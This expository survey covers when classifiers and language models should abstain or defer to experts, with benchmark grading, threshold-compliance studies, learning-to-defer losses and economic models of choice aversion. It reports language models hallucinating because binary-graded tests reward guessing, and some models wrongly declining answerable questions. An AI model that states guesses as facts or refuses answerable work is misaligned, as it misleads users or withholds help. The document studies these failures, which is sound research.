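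It is hard to tell whether the monkeys opted out at the best threshold. In another experiment of this kind, reported in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, the sure reward was about 55% of the juice for a correct choice. If only juice mattered, the monkey should have opted out only when its confidence was between 50% and 55%. With a sure reward of less than half the juice, it should never have opted out. But errors also led to a five-second timeout. If that was as bad as losing half a correct reward, the best threshold was (0.55 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 70%. Nobody knows how bad a timeout is for a monkey, and Khalvati and colleagues note that the value of juice need not grow in proportion to its volume.

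Their model also explains how an observer that reasons well can misjudge how confident to be. The observer does not know how noisy each display is, so it assumes the noise level it has learned to expect. An unusually variable display produces more strong signals by chance, and the observer treats them as reliable evidence. It becomes more confident even though its accuracy falls. This bias changes from one display to the next, so the observer cannot correct it by moving a single threshold.

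### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any answer with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. In Chow's terms, the penalty for a rejection equals the penalty for an error, so d is 1, which is above the limit of 1 − 1/n for any number of classes.

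Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used this binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about binary grading in four other well-known benchmarks, and adds that developers may use such tests to train models as well as to grade them. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models go on hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods, after training meant to stop it because developers who optimise a model for these tests are in effect teaching it to guess.

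The remedy they propose is to penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs a points and "I don't know" earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right is worth

p − (1 − p)·a,

which is positive when p is greater than a/(1 + a). Setting the penalty a to t/(1 − t) makes this threshold exactly t. The scheme is Chow's rule on a different scale. Multiplying every score by 1 − t and then adding t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, so d is 1 − t.

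Suppose two models each always answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The first declines those 40 and always scores 60, while the second guesses on them.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 57.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −220 |

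Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds. A penalty of 1/3 makes a blind guess among four options score zero on average.

They also want each question to state the confidence threshold, t. Otherwise, a model has to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be, and no model will be best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the question states t, a single model can be best at every threshold by answering exactly when its confidence is above t. They propose adding these instructions to established benchmarks, because a separate test of hallucination has little influence if all the leading tests still reward guessing.

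The rewards used in training set confidence thresholds in the same way. *TIAR* (2026) considers a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes abstaining the better choice below 50% confidence. The paper proposes varying the reward for abstaining by question, from +1, when all the model's attempts fail, to −1, when they all succeed.

### How well language models abstain

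Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

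In Artificial Analysis' revised *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. That is about two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the same answers would score about −130, while a model that declined every question would score 0.

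Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. But Argon is not among the top three by net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of good judgement, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0. In an earlier edition of the ranking, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

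Other tests include questions or instructions that a model should decline because they have no right response. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models and found that training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models that plan a robot's actions from images. Six models declined between 9.2% and 39.0% of the instructions they should have declined. They declined 41.3% of those that referred to a missing object, but only 2.6% of those where the intended object was unclear. Within the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to fewer abstentions.

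*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests models on legal questions, some of which have the correct court ruling removed from the options. Most models still picked one of the remaining rulings. The model Jev also wrongly declined 26.2% of the questions that did have a correct option, compared with less than 8% for every generative language model in the test. Some of the models, including Jev, return a probability that none of the options is right. Given one question with a correct option and one without, these models assign the higher probability to the one without between 73% and 89% of the time. A user could therefore improve the results by choosing a better threshold for declining, even where a model's own decisions are poor.

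### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model may abstain often without applying any threshold to its confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. The prompt stated the grading rule and the threshold t. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

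Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models' decisions were inconsistent across thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions. A model with fixed beliefs might answer at a low threshold and decline at a higher one, but it should never do the reverse.

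The models also did badly when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. They did somewhat better, at 0.18, on an abstract version with no question or answer.

These were small models, but larger ones have shown related problems. In eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points, though one model scored better than it would have by declining everything. Moon also cites a later case study by Kalai and others in which four frontier models abstained more as t rose, but still scored worse at t = 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by declining everything.

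*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which prompts told GPT-4o and other models to answer four-option questions, but to choose "5", a request for help, if their confidence was below a stated threshold. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, the best one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model following the rule would never have abstained. Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. Of 20 paraphrases of the GPT-4o prompt tested with a threshold of 100%, only 13 produced abstention rates above 80%.

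Remarks that should not affect a model's confidence can also change how often it abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered one model's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. Another model's rate rose by 41.3 points when a user insisted on a claim, but the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may explain part of the increase. A model that Moon trained to abstain according to the stated threshold answered only 1% of questions at t = 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered to over 90%.

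Another approach applies the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert its reply into a calibrated probability. A program then kept the answer only if this probability was above t. At t = 0.5, the program answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models that had the "I abstain" line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. On the scale where an abstention earns t, the program scored 0.092 above the score for declining every question, and the models scored 0.025 above it.

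An external threshold that corrects a model's bias on one kind of question can be wrong for another. When Moon calibrated the threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the model answered too many questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had declined them all. In the opposite direction, the model was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5.

Longer tasks are harder still, because an agent's confidence in each step does not determine how confident it should be in the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and an agent is right 90% of the time on each. If the errors always occur together, it completes the task correctly 90% of the time, but if they never do, it succeeds only 80% of the time. With a threshold of 85%, it should attempt the task in the first case and decline in the second. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM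 Agents*, studied agents built on four language models, in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The agents were also overconfident late in long tasks, which was not visible in the average over all steps.

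## Passing hard cases to a human expert

When a classifier declines a case, someone usually has to deal with it. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each declined case. But if the case goes to a radiologist or a content moderator, the actual loss depends on how often that person gets such cases right. In computer science, "learning to defer" means training a system to answer some cases itself and pass the rest to an expert. The expert's answer is final for the cases passed on, whereas a person who takes a machine's advice makes the final decision in every case.

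### The rule for passing on a case

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and consulting the expert costs k. For a case with features x, let m(x) be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and a(x) the probability that the expert is right. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), and passing the case on has an expected cost of 1 − a(x) + k. The system should therefore pass on the case when

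a(x) − k > m(x).

If the expert is equally good at every case, the expected loss from passing is constant and this is Chow's rule. Otherwise, low confidence alone is not a reason to pass. For example, a model with 55% confidence should keep a case that the expert would get right only half the time, but if the fee is less than 0.04, even a model with 95% confidence should consult an expert who would be right 99% of the time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same rule to numerical predictions, where the model should consult the expert when the expected reduction in squared error is greater than the fee.

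The expert may also know things that are not in x, such as what a patient said during the examination. The system needs only the expert's accuracy on cases that look like x, not this extra information.

With free consultation, the best possible team is right with probability E[max(m, a)], which equals both E[m] + E[max(a − m, 0)] and E[a] + E[max(m − a, 0)]. Its gain over the better of the two alone is therefore

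min{E[max(a − m, 0)], E[max(m − a, 0)]}.

A model and a human expert can do better together than either would alone only if the expert is better on some cases and the model is better on others. If the expert is better on every case, the team can do no better than to pass every case to the expert.

### Complementary errors and misrouting

Take the earlier classifier with equally common easy and hard cases, and add an expert who does equally well on both.

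| Who answers | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Expert | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model on easy cases, expert on hard ones | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Averaged over all cases, the expert's advantage on hard cases is 10 percentage points and the model's advantage on easy cases is 7.5. The team outperforms the expert alone by the smaller of these, 7.5 points.

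Now suppose the system mistakes one kind for the other at rate e. It sends a fraction e of the easy cases to the expert, losing 15 points of accuracy on each, and keeps a fraction e of the hard cases, losing 20 points on each. The team is then right on

87.5 − (15e + 20e)/2 = 87.5 − 17.5e

per cent of cases. Above e ≈ 0.43, this is less than the expert's 80%. The limit is the same as for the noisy classifier in the previous section, because an expert who is wrong 20% of the time costs as much as a rejection with a fixed cost of 0.2.

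Beyond that limit, a system given its own error rate would pass every case to the expert and score 80%. One that treated its labels as correct would score lower, falling to 78.75% at e = 0.5, where the labels are no better than coin flips.

A large enough penalty for consulting the expert lowers the limit on e. If each consultation counts a tenth as much as an error, the expert alone scores 70, the model alone 77.5 and the team 82.5 − 17.5e, so the team does better than either alone only when e is below about 0.29.

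A system might also do better by dividing the hard cases between the model and the expert. If their errors on these cases were independent, at least one of them would be right 92% of the time, and a system that could always tell which one was right would match that accuracy. If the expert is right whenever the model is, no division can beat the expert's 80%. The possible improvement therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each of them is.

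### Learning the rule from examples

Madras and others introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) write in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that this work showed that a system that accounts for the expert's strengths and biases can be more accurate and fairer than one with a fixed rejection rule.

Training requires examples labelled with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The number of errors the model and expert make together is hard to minimise directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged. Training therefore minimises a smoother quantity called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it would produce the best rule for passing on cases, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

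In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that a loss of the kind Madras and others had used is not consistent. They tested their own version of it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert. The system learned never to defer. During training, the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the classifier always looked better.

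Their alternative adds "defer" to the classifier's outputs as one more class. Let p_y be the softmax probability that the system gives to class y, and p_D the probability that it gives to deferring. If the correct class is y, the training loss is

−log p_y − log p_D if the expert was right,

−log p_y if the expert was wrong.

To see why this works, take all the cases with the same features x. Let η_y be the true probability of class y and a the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is −Σ η_y·log p_y − a·log p_D. The weights η_y and a add up to 1 + a, and the loss is smallest when the outputs are proportional to them:

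p_y = η_y/(1 + a), p_D = a/(1 + a).

The defer output p_D and the class outputs have the same denominator, so p_D is the largest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. In the two-kind example, p_D is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, for every case. The best class has an output of 0.53 on easy cases and 0.33 on hard ones, so the system answers the easy cases itself and passes the hard ones to the expert.

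A simpler method trains one model to answer and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compares the two models' confidence. This is also consistent, but the answering model may use its limited capacity on cases that the expert will take. Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods on 200 random datasets, using models that could only separate classes with a straight boundary. Their system was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average when its training left out the correct labels of cases the expert got right. When training included those labels, it only matched the simpler method.

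They also used real people's answers to CIFAR-10 images. A simulated expert, drawing its answers from those of many annotators, was right on 95.2% of images. The system and the expert together were right on 96.3%, only about 1 point more, but the expert had to label only about half the images. The system kept 52% of the images and got 99.2% of them right. This implies that the expert was right on about 93% of the rest, so the images it was given were harder than average for people too. The simpler method scored 95.1%, no better than the expert alone.

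Greater accuracy doesn't always bring greater fairness. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had a classifier and a simulated expert look for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for the expert, and 0.449 for a team that assigned tweets by comparing the two models' confidence. The way a team divides cases can therefore create a larger disparity than either member has alone.

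### What later methods corrected

The defer output is hard to interpret as a probability. Since p_D = a/(1 + a), where a is the expert's accuracy, the system's implied estimate of a is p_D/(1 − p_D). An output of 0.44 gives about 80%, but a badly fitted output of 0.6 gives 150%. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) credits Verma and others with identifying this problem in 2022. One remedy is to give each class and each expert its own yes-or-no output, which stays between 0 and 1.

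Consistency also guarantees little when the model is not flexible enough to represent the best rule. Researchers therefore look for a further property, called realizable consistency, which means that if the system can represent some combination of classifier and deferral rule that makes no errors, training should find one that makes almost none. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the older kind of loss has this property for many common types of model, although it lacks ordinary consistency. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that Mozannar and Sontag's own loss and several of its successors have ordinary consistency but lack realizable consistency.

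Training is harder with several experts. With the original loss, the denominator 1 + a becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With eight experts who are each right 80% of the time, the best class's output on easy cases is 0.128 and each expert's is 0.108. The best class's lead is therefore 0.020, down from 0.083 with one expert, although the best decision is still the same. The loss also gives more weight to cases that many experts get right. A case that six of the eight get right counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Such cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them instead of on cases where the choice between model and expert is close.

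A later loss rewards only one correct expert per case, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a rare specialist may never receive any cases. Montreuil and colleagues instead train the classifier and the estimates of each expert's accuracy as separate outputs. Of the methods they compared, only theirs stayed stable as experts were added, kept using rare specialists and beat the classifier alone on every real dataset. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a system for glaucoma screening, also has separate parts, one to estimate whether a person should see the case and another to choose among the available experts.

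Even a well-trained system can go wrong if the expert's accuracy changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the proportion of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Suppose the accuracy of the expert in the two-kind example fell by the same 11 points, from 80% to 69% on both kinds of case. The system should still pass the hard cases to the expert, but at a misrouting rate of e the team would be right on 82 − 17.5e per cent of cases, and the model alone on 77.5%. The team would lose its advantage at a misrouting rate of 0.26 instead of 0.43.

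Mou and colleagues let the system's estimate of the expert's accuracy depend on the expert's recent results. In simulations with images, chest X-rays and hate speech, this system was more accurate than one that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. However, the system observes the expert's accuracy only on cases it passes on, so if it stops passing cases to a tired expert, it may not detect when the expert has recovered.

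### Evidence from teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The pooled effects below are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

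| Comparison | Effect of combining | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better, in choices among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
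| Against the better, in creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. When people were stronger than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

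They illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 73%, 55% and 69%. On reviews, people therefore lost more than they gained by departing from the AI's answers. If the two sides' errors were independent, someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored about 95% on birds and 88% on reviews. Reviews had more room for improvement, but people could not tell when to believe the AI and when to believe themselves.

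These results are only indirect evidence about learning to defer. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the machine did not choose which cases to pass on. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because picking whichever side scored higher in each experiment tends to overstate how good the better side is.

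More recent experiments show the same average loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost all absent from the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031), which fits the argument for dividing cases by who is better at them. But these experiments may have differed in other ways, and the researchers' own checks of the automated analysis were small.

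### Deferring early in a sequence

In a sequence of actions, an expert called in too late may no longer be able to help. Suppose an agent gets the first step of a task wrong 10% of the time and an expert gets it wrong 2% of the time. The remaining steps are easy, success is worth 1 and each consultation costs 0.02. The agent can pass on the first step, which is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Or it can take the step itself and call the expert only if it goes wrong. If the expert can then repair the damage with probability s, waiting is worth

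0.9 + 0.1 × (s − 0.02) = 0.898 + 0.1s.

If the expert can repair 90% of errors (s = 0.9), waiting is worth 0.988, which is better than handing over the step in advance, because the agent consults the expert only when it needs to. If the first step is irreversible, s is 0 and waiting is worth only 0.898. The agent should hand the step to the expert in advance whenever s is below 0.62. The example is biased towards waiting because it assumes that the agent always notices its error.

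Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, apply this comparison to treatment decisions. At each step, their system estimates the patient's long-term outcome if the clinician acts now and if the machine does, allowing for later deferrals in both cases. It defers if the clinician's action is likely enough to be better than the machine's by more than a set penalty for consulting. They recommend a lower penalty in critical care than for chronic illness, which makes the system defer more readily. A system that uses only the next prediction can miss the reason to defer, because a treatment that seems harmless today may rule out a better one later.

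When to act also depends on which options will soon disappear. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a firm that orders stock from two suppliers. The cheaper supplier stops taking orders before a new demand forecast arrives, while the more expensive one stays open. If waiting costs nothing, the firm should decide on the cheaper supplier's order first and wait for the forecast before deciding on the other. More generally, they prove that an agent can put off deciding on the options that stay open if the expected gain from better information is at least as large as the loss from delay. By the same reasoning, an agent with limited access to an expert should first refer the decisions that will soon become final.

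The best step to pass on is the one where intervention would most improve the outcome, which is not always the one most likely to fail. Lin and colleagues note that two tasks can be equally likely to fail even though a simple question would rescue one and nothing could rescue the other. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, applies this idea to an assistant that may correct a player only once per game. The assistant should intervene at the position where the best correction adds most to the player's expected result, given that the player will make all the later moves. Correcting a blunder in a lost position may add nothing. The assistant usually has to decide before it has seen the rest of the game, so it may use its one correction too soon or wait too long.

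*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested deferral within sequences by letting a small language model pass uncertain steps to a larger one. On simulated household chores of up to 50 steps, one small model, Qwen3-80B, completed 68.3% of the chores alone, and GPT-5.2 completed 78.3% alone. When Qwen3-80B passed its least certain steps, about 15% of the total, to GPT-5.2, the pair completed 80.8%.

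But passing on steps at random, at a similar rate, gave 77.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the larger model at all, and the 3.8 points gained by choosing steps by uncertainty are small relative to the sampling error. The uncertainty measure was also weak, ranking a wrong step as more uncertain than a right one only about 68% of the time. Many of the small model's errors were loops, and help at almost any moment may be enough to break one.

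Early intervention can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares runs of language-model agents with and without interventions triggered by predicted failure. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded at once. Undoing a step often made the agent abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which then triggered more interventions. The paper recommends waiting until at least the third step. This advice suits agents that must continue alone after an interruption and can still correct an early mistake. If the first step is irreversible and an expert can take it over, waiting until the third step would bring the expert in too late to prevent a mistake in the first.

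## Leaving the choice to one's later self

An agent with no expert to call on can still leave a decision to its later self. For example, a buyer can order one of two coats today, or reserve both and pick one in the shop next week. Reserving both means deferring to the later self, who is a noisy chooser. Whether to defer depends on how noisy the later choice will be, as with any other chooser. It also depends on what the noise is, because a buyer who picks an unexpected coat may have made a mistake or may like it better that day.

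### One pair of coats, three values

Suppose the coats are worth 10 and 8 to the buyer on average, and the later self will choose between them by the softmax rule with β = 1, so it will pick the better coat 88% of the time. Ordering the better coat now is worth 10. If the noise is error, reserving both is worth the softmax average, 9.76. If the noise is a real change of taste, reserving both is worth the log-sum, 10.13, because the buyer takes the usually worse coat only on days when it is more attractive. If the later self has to work to choose better than at random, reserving both is worth 9.43 after subtracting that effort.

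| Noise level β | Noise is error | Noise is taste | Better choice takes effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.96 | 10.01 | 9.66 |
| 1 | 9.76 | 10.13 | 9.43 |
| 2 | 9.46 | 10.63 | 9.24 |
| 5 | 9.20 | 12.57 | 9.10 |

The buyer's behaviour in the shop is the same in all three columns, yet more noise makes reserving both coats more attractive if the noise is taste, and less attractive otherwise. The taste column rises without limit as β grows because the buyer's tastes vary more, and the buyer can always take whichever coat suits the day. These figures assume that the taste shocks average zero, so a coat ordered today is worth 10 or 8 on average, depending on the coat.

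### The log-sum and the softmax average

A short calculation connects these values. Write L for the log-sum, β·ln Σ exp(uⱼ/β). Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and multiplying by β gives β·ln πᵢ = uᵢ − L, so for every option i

L = uᵢ − β·ln πᵢ.

Averaging both sides with the choice probabilities as weights gives

L = Σ πᵢuᵢ + β·H, with H = −Σ πᵢ·ln πᵢ.

The log-sum is therefore the softmax average plus β times H, where H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. H is 0 if one option is certain and has its maximum, ln n, if all n options are equally likely. For the two coats, H is 0.365 and L is 9.76 + 0.37 = 10.13.

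If the noise is taste, β·H is the average taste shock of the coat that the buyer picks. With softmax choice, the equation for a single option then means that each coat is worth 10.13 on average on the days when the buyer picks it. The coat that is usually worth 8 needs an average shock of 2.13 to reach that value, so the buyer rarely picks it.

Real noise is probably a mixture of changing taste and error. Suppose a share s of each shock is a real change in value and the rest is misjudgement. Reserving both coats is then worth 9.76 + 0.365s, which exceeds 10 only if s is above 65%. At β = 2, a share of 46% is enough. Woodford's evidence that people reverse their choices within minutes suggests that s is small for simple repeated choices, so committing would be better there. The share may be much larger for a coat that someone will choose after seeing the winter weather.

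### When better choice takes effort

The effort reading starts from another property of the log-sum. If a chooser could pick any probabilities q instead of the softmax ones, then

Σ qᵢuᵢ + β·H(q) = L − β·Σ qᵢ·ln(qᵢ/πᵢ).

The last sum is the relative entropy of q with respect to π, which measures how far q is from π. It is never negative and is 0 only if q = π, so softmax probabilities maximise the expected payoff plus β times the entropy.

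Now suppose that picking at random takes no effort, and that departing from random choice lowers the payoff by β times the relative entropy of q with respect to the uniform distribution, which is ln n − H(q). The net payoff is then Σ qᵢuᵢ + β·H(q) − β·ln n. The last term is a constant, so softmax is still optimal, and it gives a net payoff of L − β·ln n. For the coats, random choice is worth 9. Effort raises the average payoff to 9.76, and subtracting 0.33 for the effort leaves 9.43. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) traces this account of softmax choice to Mattsson and Weibull (2002).

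The uniform starting point is a strong assumption. In 2013, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun described decisions as penalized departures from a default that need not be uniform. If the default picks option i with probability dᵢ, the chooser picks it with a probability proportional to dᵢ·exp(uᵢ/β). The payoff minus the penalty is then β·ln Σ dᵢ·exp(uᵢ/β), which never exceeds the value of the best option. If the buyer's default is to take the better coat 90% of the time, reserving both is worth 9.91, compared with 9.43 under a uniform default.

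In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived a default of this kind from the cost of information. Their chooser does not know what the options are worth and can learn about them at a cost proportional to the expected fall in entropy. The default probability of an option is how often the chooser takes it overall, and if the options look alike beforehand, the result is softmax. A buyer who already knows which coat is better has nothing to learn and, in this theory, takes the coat worth 10 without effort. The figure of 9.43 applies to a buyer who knows that one coat is worth 10 and the other 8, but not which, and for whom ordering either coat now is worth only 9.

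The same ignorance also makes deferring worthwhile under the other two readings. The table gives the incentive to defer, Δ, for a buyer who knows which coat is better and for one who doesn't. The effort figures assume a uniform default.

| What the noise is | Value of reserving both | Δ if the buyer knows | Δ if the buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 9.76 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| Taste | 10.13 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
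| Effort | 9.43 | −0.57 | 0.43 |

### Preference for flexibility

A person who is sure of their future tastes should value a set of options only for its best member. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people for whom a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, but two sets combined may be strictly better than either alone. Suppose a diner values fish at 10 and meat at 8 on half of all evenings, and the reverse on the other half. Booking a table at a restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 9 on average, while booking at a restaurant that serves both is worth 10.

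Kreps proved a converse under one more condition, which is that if adding some options to a set gains nothing, adding them to any larger set that contains the first gains nothing either. A person who satisfies these conditions behaves as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each set by adding up the best it offers under each one. The list is inferred from choices between sets, and many different lists can fit the same choices. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini obtained a unique list by including lotteries among the options. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer to commit, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts. In *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (2014), Sadowski and Krishna extended the analysis to repeated decisions and found that a stronger preference for flexibility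 corresponds to more widely spread beliefs about future tastes.

The log-sum describes one such person, whose taste for each option is drawn independently from the extreme value distribution. Adding any option to a set raises its log-sum, even if the option is worse than the others or a copy of one of them. A set of n identical options worth u each has a log-sum of u + β·ln n. At β = 1, ten identical coats worth 10 each would therefore be worth 12.30 together to a buyer who will wear only one.

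Fudenberg and Strzalecki give an example in which this affects a larger decision. A student can start work now and later do one job, or go to college and later choose between two jobs. Suppose college is as pleasant as working now and all three later jobs are equally good. Without discounting, a student who values sets by the log-sum goes to college two thirds of the time, only because college leads to two jobs instead of one. This makes sense if the student may come to prefer either of the two. But if they are the same position under two names, the prediction depends on how the economist listed the jobs.

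### Choice aversion

Fudenberg and Strzalecki add a parameter κ, for choice aversion, that lowers the value of larger sets. A set of n options is then worth

L − κ·β·ln n.

With κ = 0 this is the log-sum, and with κ = 1 it is the net payoff of a chooser whose effort starts from a uniform default. Adding an option that attracts probability q raises L by −β·ln(1 − q) and raises the penalty by κ·β·ln((n + 1)/n). The new option is therefore welcome if

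q > 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ.

When the buyer can choose between the coat worth 10 and the coat worth 8, they pick the less valuable one 12% of the time, so they want to reserve both only if κ is below 0.18.

At κ = 1, a new option raises the set's net payoff after effort only if it attracts more than an equal share of the choices, or equivalently, if its value exceeds the present net payoff. Similarly, an option raises the softmax average only if it is worth more than the present average. But the two thresholds differ. For example, adding a coat worth 9.6 to coats worth 10 and 8 lowers the softmax average from 9.76 to 9.70 but raises the net payoff from 9.43 to 9.49.

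No single value of κ represents the effect of errors, because the penalty depends only on the number of options, while the loss from errors also depends on the options' values. The following figures show the effect, at β = 1, of adding a second option to one worth 10.

| Value of the added option | Change if noise is error | Change if noise is taste | Change if choice takes effort |
|---|---|---|---|
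| 10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.24 | 0.13 | −0.57 |
| 0 | about 0 | about 0 | −0.69 |

Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest distinguishing κ = 0 from κ = 1 by asking a person to choose between a single option and a pair of options that the person would pick equally often. Someone with κ = 0 prefers the pair, while someone with κ = 1 is indifferent. The first row shows that this test cannot separate effort from error. Adding a hopeless option could separate them, because an error-prone person almost never picks it, while a person whose default is uniform has to spend effort avoiding it. But people can probably dismiss a hopeless option at a glance, in which case the uniform default overstates the effort.

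A magazine subscriber commits to every issue, while a non-subscriber decides each time whether to buy. Fudenberg and Strzalecki ignore the price and show that a reader who would skip each issue with probability π is more likely than not to subscribe if κ is above −ln(1 − π)/ln 2. The threshold is 0.51 for a reader who would skip 30% of issues. It rises to 1 for a reader who would skip half, so only someone who finds choosing very unpleasant would be likely to give up the option of skipping that many.

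Choice aversion also affects when people want to decide. Suppose the coat will arrive two periods from now, and the buyer can pick one next period or on delivery. The buyer discounts payoffs by a factor δ = 0.9 per period. If the buyer chooses next period, the options are then worth 9 and 7.2, and their log-sum is 9.15, or 8.24 today. If the buyer chooses on delivery, the log-sum is 10.13, or 8.20 today. A buyer with κ = 0 therefore prefers to choose early, although the coat arrives no sooner. With κ = 1, choosing early is worth 7.61 today and choosing on delivery is worth 7.64, so the buyer prefers to wait.

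Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that this holds for any set of options. If κ = 0, choosing has a value of its own, and an impatient person wants to do it sooner. If κ is 1 or more, choosing is a burden, and an impatient person puts it off.

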